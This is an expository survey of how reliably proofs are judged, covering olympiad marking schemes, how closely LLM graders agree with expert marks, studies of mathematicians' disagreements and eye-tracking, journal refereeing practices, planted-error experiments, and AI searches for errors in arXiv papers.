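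Some contests require graders to agree on every mark. At USEMO, two or three graders read each submission and discuss any solution they marked differently until they agree.

### How schemes change automated grading

Ma and colleagues tested automated grading with and without a marking scheme. They gave OpenAI's o3 the same proofs with different materials and compared its marks with the experts' marks.

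| Materials given to o3 | Average size of error, in marks | Within one mark of the experts | Bias, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Without any materials, o3 was too generous by almost a mark, mainly on bad proofs. It gave 7 marks to one solution of a 2022 Putnam problem. With the reference solution and the marking scheme, it gave the same solution 1 mark, because it found that a crucial inequality fails in some cases. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs whose marks differed most between these two setups. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation concealed a fundamental logical error. The materials therefore helped o3 find errors as well as decide how many marks to deduct, perhaps because it could compare the proof with a correct one.

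Part of the improvement arose because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues replaced them with new schemes, written by the same model from the same instructions, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Adding the original scheme to the reference solution had reduced the error by 0.37 marks, but adding a new one reduced it by only 0.17. About half the benefit therefore came from having the scheme the experts had used, so the "correct" mark for a proof depends partly on which of several reasonable schemes the graders use.

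Agreement also depends on which proofs are being graded. Ma and colleagues' final grader took the median of five marks from o3, and 77.7% of its marks were within one point of the experts'. The same grader reached 93.1% on solutions by two much weaker models, because about 70% of those solutions had earned 0 marks, and such solutions are easy to grade.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A difference of seven marks counts 49 times as much as a difference of one. The two experts scored 0.76 with each other. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, and without them the best model scored 0.53. The gap between models and experts is probably wider than these scores show, because the study compared the models with the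 mark that the experts finally agreed on, which should be less noisy than either expert's first mark. A model as accurate as one of the experts should therefore have scored above 0.76.

The researchers also tried having a model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which mark was fairest. This raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.33 to 0.57, but the best score with any model was 0.66. They also tested instructions from ProofAutoGrader, the automated grader that *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* introduced alongside IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems. These instructions led to slightly lower agreement than those of Ma and colleagues with all four models in the comparison. The choice of model mattered more than the choice between these two sets of instructions. With the instructions of Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64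 and Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.24. Newer models may well do better.

Another automated grader, RefGrader (2025), derives its marking schemes from reference solutions. According to *QEDBENCH*, work of this kind has shown that automated marks can correlate highly with human ones on olympiad problems. But high correlation doesn't mean the marks agree, since a grader that gave every proof two marks more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

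*QEDBENCH* compares two marking schemes for the same university-level proofs. The expert version requires a sound argument but lets the writer skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course version follows textbook definitions and penalises writers for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The choice of scheme made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the human marks, with a correlation of 0.69 under the expert version and 0.67 under the course version. The paper concludes that the model's own standard of correctness largely overrides the scheme.

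The result has other possible explanations. A proof with a fatal error fails under both versions, so the two may agree about most proofs. The human graders, who used only the expert version, also departed from their instructions, often deducting half the marks or more when a solution relied on advanced theorems to get past the main derivation. The result doesn't conflict with that of Ma and colleagues, who found large differences between grading with a scheme and grading without one.

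*QEDBENCH* scores proofs from 0 to 1 and counts 0.9 or higher as a pass. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the human graders failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. If the human graders were right, these are the models' false acceptance rates, and they are high even though the models had a detailed marking scheme for every problem.

### What a scheme cannot settle

Graders who can see what is wrong with a proof may still have to judge what the writer meant before they can apply the marking scheme. One *QEDBENCH* problem concerns a network in which every set containing exactly half the points has many neighbours. A correct proof has to apply this fact to larger sets, which takes one extra line to choose half the network's points from the larger set and use the fact on those. A proof that omits this line gets 0.9, a pass, if the writer clearly intended it, but 0.75, a fail, if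 the writer seems to think that the fact applies to larger sets directly. Two graders can therefore read the scheme in the same way, notice the same omission, and still give opposite verdicts because they disagree about what the writer meant.

Unforeseen methods are a bigger problem, particularly when an AI system writes the scheme. For ProofBench, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. But the experts complained that partial credit typically followed the steps of the official solution. On a 2024 USEMO problem, the official scheme gave credit for how strong a bound a contestant proved, by any method. The AI-written schemes gave credit for steps along one route, so a contestant who proved a useful bound another way could have earned nothing for it.

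A scheme can help graders notice an error that its author expected. The scheme for one 2019 USEMO problem describes a common wrong approach and explains why it fails. But a scheme may also make unlisted errors easier to miss, if graders look for the milestones and pay less attention to the steps between them. Ma and colleagues' automated grader, for example, tended to reward solutions that mirrored the scheme. It is not clear from these studies whether human experts make the same mistake.

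### Following the scheme or using it as a reference

Detailed schemes are most useful when many people grade many scripts. Contestants should lose the same number of marks for a known flaw no matter who grades their work, and a grader who has to defend a mark can point to a written rule. Strict rules also help weaker graders. When Ma and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow the scheme strictly, its average error fell from 1.34 marks to 1.23.

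The argument for flexibility is that nobody can list every case in advance. Chen advises problem captains to write for "normal" papers and not to try to invent every bizarre mistake. Ma and colleagues likewise told their experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. When they tested o3, a stronger grader than Gemini, its average error was 0.96 with flexible instructions and 1.10 with strict ones. However, this comparison somewhat favoured flexibility, because the experts who supplied the correct marks had also used the scheme flexibly.

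The better approach depends mostly on how many solutions fall outside the scheme. If there are only a few, Chen recommends that the problem captain decide all of them, so that differences between graders don't affect contestants with unusual solutions. The drawback is that any bias the captain has, such as being too lenient towards unfamiliar methods, will affect all of these decisions.

If many solutions fall outside the scheme, the captain does most of the grading. This could easily happen with AI-written proofs. *QEDBENCH* found that models often replaced the expected textbook argument with an advanced theorem. A scheme built around the textbook argument is little help in judging whether that theorem applies.

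A scheme of this kind also requires somebody to have solved the problem already. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* acknowledges that new theorems in peer review have no reference solution or marking scheme, and that writing a good scheme without a solution is still an open problem. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, sorts proofs into four broad categories instead of awarding marks out of 7. But a mathematician reading a new proof still has to decide, without an agreed list of deductions, whether each omitted step is a harmless gap or a fatal one.

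## Why professional mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid

Researchers have studied how mathematicians judge proofs by giving them short arguments, without a marking scheme, and asking whether each is a valid proof. Most of the arguments are at undergraduate level, so difficulty alone should not explain much of the disagreement.

### Eight mathematicians and eight arguments

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematics professors judge up to eight arguments about whole numbers. All did research and had refereed papers, but none specialised in number theory. Weber told them that students had written the first four, which were all attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The other four were harder, and Weber presented them as possible submissions to an expository journal. The professors thought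 aloud as they read. They had 45 minutes for the harder arguments, and most did not reach the last two.

| Argument | Nature of the argument | Valid | Invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Flawed: confused algebra | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| b | Valid but awkwardly written | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| c | Leaves a gap | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| d | Flawed: assumes its conclusion | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| e | Valid | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| f | Flawed: relies on a false claim | 0 | 8 | 0 |
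| g | Valid | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h | Valid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In 24 readings of plainly flawed arguments, the professors never accepted one. This is encouraging, but judges who accepted 10% of such arguments would still have about an 8% chance of accepting none in 24 independent readings. Some of the flaws were also conspicuous. Argument d, for example, assumes in its second line that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it is supposed to prove.

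Argument f was a better test. It is a purported proof that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of 4. It relies on the claim that every number of this form has a prime factor of the same form. This is false, since 21 is one more than a multiple of 4 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, are not.

The professors seldom proved the steps they accepted. Weber counted 225 occasions when a professor read a claim that they could reasonably judge. They accepted the claim at once without comment in 122 cases, rejected it in 20 and could not decide in 6. In the remaining 77 cases, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the claim. They constructed a short proof in 15 of these cases, reasoned informally from the properties of the numbers involved in 33, and relied on examples in 19. The other 10 fitted no category.

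Two professors used different methods to check the claim that no perfect square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. One expanded (2k + 1)² and saw that an odd square always leaves remainder 1. The other squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, noticed that the remainders were all 0 or 1, tried 24 as well, and accepted the claim. Another professor tried only a = 2 before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even a.

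These claims are all true, so the shortcuts did no harm. Weber suggests that the professors may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof, or may have settled for a high degree of confidence. Settling for confidence is riskier when the judge is looking for errors, because a false claim can easily hold in the first few cases anyone tries.

### A gap that everyone noticed

Argument c, the one the professors disagreed about, is only five lines long. It starts with integers n and x for which n² = 3x, rewrites the equation as n · n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n.

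This conclusion needs a reason. The same reasoning would fail with 4 in place of 3, because 4 divides 6 · 6 = 36 but does not divide 6. The step works for 3 because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of the factors. This theorem does not appear in argument c.

All eight professors noticed that the theorem would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether the student could leave it out. One judged the argument invalid, reasoning that the exercise would be silly if the class already knew the theorem, so the student needed to justify the step. Another called the argument correct and valid but also worried about what the class had proved. A third would have accepted the argument from Weber but could not judge a student's version without knowing what the student had been taught.

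Four of the eight professors could not decide whether one step in argument e was justified, although one of the four thought the proof was "probably valid". If they had been forced to choose, some of their uncertainty would have turned into disagreement.

### Larger groups of judges

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) required 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England to judge six arguments as either valid or invalid. Five of the arguments came from Weber's study, and the sixth was new and involved exponentials and logarithms. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but the undergraduates did not.

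On the other three, the mathematicians disagreed widely. Six accepted the new argument and six rejected it, so two picked at random would have given the same verdict only 45% of the time. One mathematician couldn't tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm the writer was using. Mathematicians often define one function in terms of the other, so a proof that mixes up the order can be circular. Even so, she said "I bet it works". Another thought the argument was probably valid but was uneasy about how much calculus it assumed, and neither identified a false statement.

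*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because a single flaw is enough to reject a proof, whereas accepting one requires being satisfied with every step.

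Inglis and colleagues then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their verdict. The researchers concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs among them, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might not share their view.

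These results are compatible. Researchers who study disagreement tend to choose arguments that people might disagree about, so a 6–6 split is weak evidence about how often mathematicians disagree in their ordinary work. The consensus that Weber and Czocher found shows that mathematicians rarely reject a straightforward valid proof, but not how often they accept a flawed one.

### How experts read a proof

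Inglis and Alcock also used cameras hidden in the computer screen to record where participants looked while judging the arguments. This meant participants did not have to describe what they were doing, since describing it can change how people read.

The mathematicians spent 45% of their viewing time on formulas and the rest on the surrounding text, while the students spent 55% on formulas. The mathematicians also moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as an effort to work out the unstated reason for each step. The mathematicians spent an average of 349 seconds on the formulas, which implies about 13 minutes for all six arguments, or roughly two minutes each, and an expert could easily miss something in that time.

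The recordings also contradict what mathematicians say about their own reading. Several professors in Weber's study said that they first read through a proof for the overall picture and then went back for the details. Someone who reads this way should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians at Loughborough first looked at it after half of their reading time had passed, on average.

*Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) recorded experts reading whole research papers, and individual proofs within them, and again found no evidence of skimming. This counts against one possible explanation for the earlier result, that those proofs were too short to skim.

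Telling experts to check a proof may not change how they read it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to understand one proof and assess the validity of another. Their eye movements differed negligibly between the two tasks. Eye movements can't show whether a reader is thinking more critically, but the result is a reason to be cautious when a judge says they read a proof with special care.

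### Whether the author's name changes the verdict

Six of Weber's eight professors said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's. One reason was that they expected students to justify more. Another was that they trusted mathematicians more. Four said they would be more inclined to think a doubtful-looking step was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that giving every student the benefit of the doubt would make it impossible to finish grading.

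*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports three experiments on whether naming an argument's author makes it more persuasive. In some situations, both undergraduates and research mathematicians found an argument more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name than when it was anonymous. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that the name matters only if the reader is already unsure about the argument. If so, authority would have the most influence on the proofs where an independent verdict is most useful.

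*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) analyses interviews with nine mathematicians at an American university. The interviewers showed each mathematician three proofs with small omissions, such as an undefined variable, and said a colleague had presented them in a lecture. They then showed the same proofs again, said a student had written them, and asked for a mark out of ten. Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's proofs and were more critical of the student's. One had assumed that a colleague's proof would be correct.

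This comparison doesn't isolate bias. The student version always came second, so the mathematicians had more chance to notice omissions, and being asked the same question again may have prompted them to look for a difference. They also had legitimate reasons to judge the two versions differently. Several said that a lecturer may leave a gap for the class to think about, while a student has to show that they understand the step. Some also expected less detail in an exam than in homework.

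Mathematicians can reasonably consider the author when estimating whether a theorem is true, since some authors are right more often than others. But a judge may also check a trusted author's proof less carefully and so miss more errors. Anyone who then relies on the judge's verdict may count the author's reputation twice, once in their own estimate and again in the judge's.

Presentation can also affect how persuasive an argument seems. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that mathematicians and successful undergraduates were more persuaded by a picture when a passage of text described it. The description may have added little to the case for the claim.

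Mathematicians also differ in how much they trust other people's checking. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians’ Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a research institute in Germany. On average, their strongest reason for accepting a theorem in their own work was having checked the proof step by step themselves. Full professors relied less than postdoctoral researchers on publication in a journal or on checks by other mathematicians. These are self-reports, and the eye-tracking studies show mathematicians can be wrong about their own habits.

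### Different standards or overlooked errors

Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the disagreements, apart from matters of style. Mathematicians may apply different standards of rigour, so they see the same gap but disagree about whether it matters. Or they may share a standard, but some overlook a problem that others notice.

Argument c is the clearest evidence for different standards, because the professors' spoken comments show that they had all noticed the gap. The 2013 study also suggests different standards, because most of the mathematicians who accepted the calculus argument kept their verdict after seeing the objection. Some may have been reluctant to back down, however, and the minority who changed their verdict may well have overlooked something. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians is weaker evidence. It could reflect different customs, but applied mathematicians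 may also be less likely to notice a problem with definitions.

Mathematicians reliably reject plainly flawed arguments, which suggests that they share standards of validity. In *Rigour and Proof*, Tatton-Brown (2023) asks why mathematicians are so good at resolving disputes about validity. That success would be hard to explain if their standards differed widely. Mathematicians have also accepted invalid proofs through oversight. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro (2023) mentions Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before they recognised that it was wrong, because they had missed an error rather than applied a looser standard than their successors.

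Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of flaw. Judges disagree about a visible gap because they have different views on what a writer may leave out, whereas they accept a false step because they do not notice that it is false. The experiments mostly show disagreement about gaps, since errors are harder to miss in a short argument. Oversights should be more common in long research proofs.

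As with university marking, different causes of disagreement need different remedies. When standards differ, the judges need to know who the proof is for and which results the writer may assume. It also helps to ask separately whether each step is true and whether the writer has justified it sufficiently. Adding judges does little in this case, because if half of all mathematicians would accept a certain gap, a larger panel will only measure that split more precisely.

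Extra judges can help a great deal with oversights, as long as they don't all miss the same ones. A clearer standard would not have helped anyone notice Kempe's error. Judges who disagree can show each other their objections to find out whether one of them missed a flaw or they have different standards. A judge who missed the flaw will usually change their verdict, while one who has a different standard will probably keep it.

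Disagreement over standards is the less serious problem for someone who mainly wants to know whether a theorem is true, as long as the judges can fill the gap in the proof themselves. Argument c may deserve a low mark, but its conclusion is true and every professor knew how to complete the argument. If nobody has filled the gap, "I bet it works" is a guess, and the missing step may be false.

### Transferable, fixable and corrigible proofs

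For judges to share a standard, someone has to choose one. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a proof acceptable in research mathematics, and D'Alessandro compares three of them.

Easwaran proposes that an acceptable proof must be *transferable*, meaning that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the text of the proof and what they already know. Such a proof may contain gaps if it is clear what is missing and an expert can supply it without much creativity. A grader who follows this standard should pass argument c if the intended reader is a mathematician, since all eight professors knew the theorem it needed. The grader should fail a proof if filling a gap would require an open-ended search for a new idea.

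Habgood-Coote and Tanswell observe that mathematicians also accept some proofs that contain real mistakes, as long as the proofs are *fixable*, meaning that other experts could correct the mistakes without developing significant new mathematics. Their main example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is so long that no one person can check all of it. Group theorists treat the classification as a theorem even though they are still finding and repairing errors in the proof.

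Fixability alone is too weak a grading standard, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell do not claim it is sufficient. D'Alessandro imagines a poorly prepared student who half remembers a textbook proof and writes a few confused lines. Any calculus teacher could repair them, but the student hasn't given an acceptable proof. The same problem would arise with Weber's argument d, which an expert could "fix" by replacing the circular reasoning with a correct proof, though very little of the student's argument would be left.

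D'Alessandro therefore proposes that an acceptable proof must be *corrigible*, meaning that it is correct in outline, has a clear and workable plan, and contains only errors that the expert community can repair. Argument c meets this standard, but argument d does not.

The proposal also fits the reception of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a question from 1904 about three-dimensional shapes. Kleiner and Lott worked through Perelman's papers in detail and found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. But every problem they found could be corrected with Perelman's own methods, and mathematicians credit him with the proof.

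Two studies could report different false acceptance rates for equally careful judges if they use different standards for an acceptable proof. Accepting Perelman's original papers was a false acceptance if any substantial mistake makes a proof unacceptable, but it was the right verdict if the mistakes only have to be fixable.

D'Alessandro defends the more tolerant standard partly by arguing that checking every detail would slow mathematics down, and that mathematicians re-examine important proofs so many times that they will eventually find most of the mistakes that matter. This is a good argument for a research community that has years to correct itself, but a much weaker one for a grader whose verdict becomes a benchmark score or a training signal, because perhaps nobody will ever read that proof again.

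Corrigibility also requires the grader to predict what other experts could repair, and that prediction can be wrong. Jordan gave a proof that a closed curve which never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two regions. For some time mathematicians thought the proof was hopeless, and the first widely accepted proof, by Veblen, used entirely different methods. Many now consider the flaws in Jordan's proof modest and repairable. Graders who share this standard can therefore still disagree about whether anyone could fix a flaw.

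## What journal referees check and how many errors they miss

When a mathematician submits a proof to a journal, the editor asks a referee to check it. The referee has no marking scheme or reference solution. The argument is new, and it may run to dozens of pages. Refereeing is therefore a better guide than exam marking or experiments with five-line arguments to how well experts can grade research proofs.

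Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) gives the most detailed account of what referees do. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 full referee reports, 120 shorter opinions and 50 emails. Most of the journals the editors discussed rank highly, so the account probably describes better-than-average refereeing.

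### How a referee reads a paper

Greiffenhagen describes in a companion paper how editors at the most prestigious journals first ask for "quick opinions" on whether a result is significant. If the replies are favourable, the editor looks for someone to check the proofs, often a younger mathematician with more time. Usually only one person does this. One editor called a second check a waste of time because a single one already takes so much effort.

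The editors, who also referee papers, said that refereeing one took them eight to ten hours on average. Some papers took 50 hours, and one took six weeks. Reported times in other disciplines range from two to six hours.

Referees do not spread this time evenly. Many of the editors said they don't read line by line. They first work out the structure of the argument and decide which steps they could carry out themselves with known techniques, then concentrate on the rest. A specialist who has already tried the problem may know where the difficulty lies, and one editor described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 for this reason.

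Referees also look closely at anything suspicious, such as a lemma that is stronger than related results would suggest, a method that seems too weak to prove what the author claims, or a sudden drop in detail. They pay far less attention to steps that look plausible. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the rest.

This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it works only if the errors are where the referee looks. The author has already checked the obviously difficult steps, so any remaining error is quite likely to be in a step that seemed routine. That step may also seem routine to a referee with similar training.

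Referees may also be wrong about their own habits, as mathematicians were in the eye-tracking studies.

Referees usually know who wrote a paper, and they check some authors' work less carefully than others'. The editors described this trust as limited. A referee may check less closely when an expert writes about a familiar subject, but more closely when the same person moves into a new one. Recent PhD students get closer scrutiny because they have no record, and some established authors get it because their papers are known to be sloppy. Editors justify trusting authors partly by holding them responsible for any errors, which may be a fair way to assign blame but does not make the errors easier to find.

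### Gaps and outright mistakes

Referees seldom report a mistake that invalidates the main result. They report gaps much more often, and they may not know whether a gap is serious. One referee said so in a report, and another wrote in a second report that an earlier objection no longer made sense to them.

Authors can usually fill such gaps, but occasionally a referee's question exposes a real error. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's last theorem, the referee Nick Katz kept emailing him questions. Wiles answered them easily until one revealed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the same flaw earlier, when he listened to Wiles lecture on the proof. This is only one case, but it suggests that experts who have to question each step can catch errors they miss when following along.

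Sometimes neither side can convince the other. One editor and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they believed was wrong but did not find the mistake. A more famous dispute is over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Mochizuki posted the proof in 2012, and a journal where he is chief editor published it in 2021. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that it was not a proof. When Greiffenhagen wrote, some mathematicians accepted it, others thought it flawed, and many had suspended judgement.

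Most of the editors believed that serious mistakes are rare in published papers. Their experience is weak evidence for this, because they hear only about mistakes that somebody has found. One of them had withdrawn his own paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after discovering in the galley proofs a serious mistake that the referee had missed.

### What editors expect of referees

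Editors disagree on how thorough a referee should be. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports on a questionnaire sent to 27 editors of mathematics journals, 13 of whom replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about checking, six thought the referee should check every proof in detail and five thought checking some of them was enough. One of the six added that, realistically, they were happy to find a referee who checked some. The editors' estimates of how long the checking should take ranged from 5 to 80 hours.

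The editors also estimated what share of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average estimate was 52%, with 61% at top journals and 43% at middle-ranking ones. These figures are the impressions of about four editors at each level. They also don't show how often journals accept incorrect papers, since a paper that a referee checks carelessly may still be correct.

Greiffenhagen summarises two other small studies with similar findings. Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and found that some referees check every detail while others trust certain authors. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees typically check in detail only the results that look surprising or suspicious.

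A reader of a published paper cannot tell what kind of check it received. In some of the reports in Greiffenhagen's study, referees certify that everything is correct, while in others they say only that the results seem correct. Editors also described reports that commented on only the first half of a paper. They may publish such a paper anyway because they have already held it for so long.

### Experiments with planted errors

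No one appears to have directly measured how many errors mathematics referees miss. The most straightforward way would be to plant errors in a paper and count how many the referees report, as medical journals have done.

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who responded missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* test papers that each contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 (29%) in the first paper, and training made little difference to later results.

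Reviewers can miss most of a paper's errors and still reject it, because one serious error is enough for rejection and a reviewer who has found it may stop looking. Only 15 of Baxt and colleagues' reviewers recommended acceptance. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing every error is about 5% in a paper with nine errors and 71% in a paper with one.

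A flawed proof may well contain only one serious error, so the rate for single errors is more relevant. But the 71% may not apply to mathematics, because the planted errors concerned things like how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, and medical reviewers spend less time on a paper than mathematics referees do. A mathematics referee also has the whole argument in the paper, while a medical reviewer cannot repeat the trial. The experiments still show that experts can miss most of the serious errors in a paper from their own field, even when nobody has tried to make it especially persuasive.

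### Experiments with two committees

Computer science conferences have tested their reviewing by giving the same papers to two committees. The largest experiment took place in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, duplicated a random 10% of submissions without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 (23%) of the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when the first reports came out, a kappa of about 0.35. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have failed with the other.

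The result was much the same as in a smaller experiment in 2014, when two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses reviewers' scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. With four reviewers per paper, they would have disagreed on 18–24% of papers, depending on the year, with no robust trend.

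Most of this disagreement seems to be about taste. In 2021 the organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four of the 203 disputed papers for this reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Fatal flaws came up in only about 3% of the disagreements.

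Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed the people who had overseen the disputed papers and received comments on 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, respondents said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some reported that one committee had found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) attributed about half of the variation in the 2014 experiment's recommendations to subjective opinion.

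The four rejected papers show that a whole committee can miss a fatal flaw, but not how often this happens. To calculate a miss rate, we would also need to know how many flawed papers both committees caught and how many both accepted. The flawed papers that both caught are not counted separately from ordinary rejections, and nobody knows how many both accepted.

Taste also explains some disagreements about algorithms papers. Hannah Bast had two committees judge the same 51 submissions to the practical track of the European Symposium on Algorithms in 2018. She reports in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM) that their lists of accepted papers overlapped by 58%. The committees agreed well about the weakest papers, and neither considered accepting a paper that the other clearly rejected. They disagreed most sharply about a paper that every reviewer on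 one committee praised for its strong results, while the other committee doubted that the results meant much.

Geist and colleagues measured how closely referees within each of several fields agreed, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. Kappa was 0.78 at one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. They treat this as an indication, but not proof, that refereeing is more objective in fields that rely on deduction.

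However, kappa is a poor measure of how well referees catch errors. Suppose 20% of submissions are flawed and both referees reject all of them, but each tosses a coin to decide whether a correct paper is interesting enough to accept. They agree on 60% of papers. Chance agreement is 52%, so kappa is only 0.17, even though no flawed paper is accepted. Two referees who never look at a proof but have identical taste would have a kappa of 1. The high value at the mathematics conference may only mean that mathematicians agree on what is interesting.

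### Searches for errors in mathematics papers

AI systems can now look for errors in hundreds of mathematics papers at once. MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics, ran such a search in 2026, which team member Tim Gehrunger summarises in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without journal publication. The model then searched for explicit counterexamples to them.

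| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the wording is false but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

In the earlier group, 39 papers had a major error and 200 had a minor one. Gehrunger says each counterexample was verified and classified by severity as part of the study. He does not say who or what verified them, or how the team selected the papers, so it is hard to know how far the percentages apply to mathematics papers in general.

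The search also leaves out many kinds of error. A counterexample can show that a theorem is false as stated, but not that the proof of a true theorem is wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, notes that MathArena evaluated only each paper's main results. The share of papers with a serious flaw in a proof could therefore be well above 6%.

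The same report describes a test of how well AI systems find known problems. Its benchmark, MathErrataBench, contains 717 problems in 200 arXiv papers, mostly in numerical analysis. Most of the problems come from corrections the authors made in later versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the problems, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. The next best model found 54%.

Even GPT-6 Astra found every listed problem in only 46% of the papers. The scoring also favoured it, because false alarms were not penalised and it reported about 15 problems per paper, at least twice as many as any other model. The models might do worse on errors that everyone has overlooked, since somebody had already noticed most of the listed problems. The benchmark cannot show how common errors are, because the researchers chose papers with known corrections.

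Neither project measures how often referees miss errors, since arXiv papers need not have gone through peer review. To estimate that, researchers would have to run the same search on the papers submitted to journals and on the papers those journals publish. If 6% of submissions and 3% of published papers had a major error, a flawed paper would be about half as likely to get through as a correct one. If both figures were 6%, refereeing would not reduce the share of papers with major errors.

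There is a little evidence about errors in papers published in journals. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. Some of the stated theorems had counterexamples. In one of his own papers, the proof of a theorem was wrong but the theorem still seemed to hold.

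Five papers out of a few dozen is between about 10% and 20%, but the sample was not random and included at least one paper whose calculations Castillo-Ramirez already doubted. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. His experience does suggest that confirming an error is much faster than refereeing, since he could verify a specific objection in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper might take weeks.

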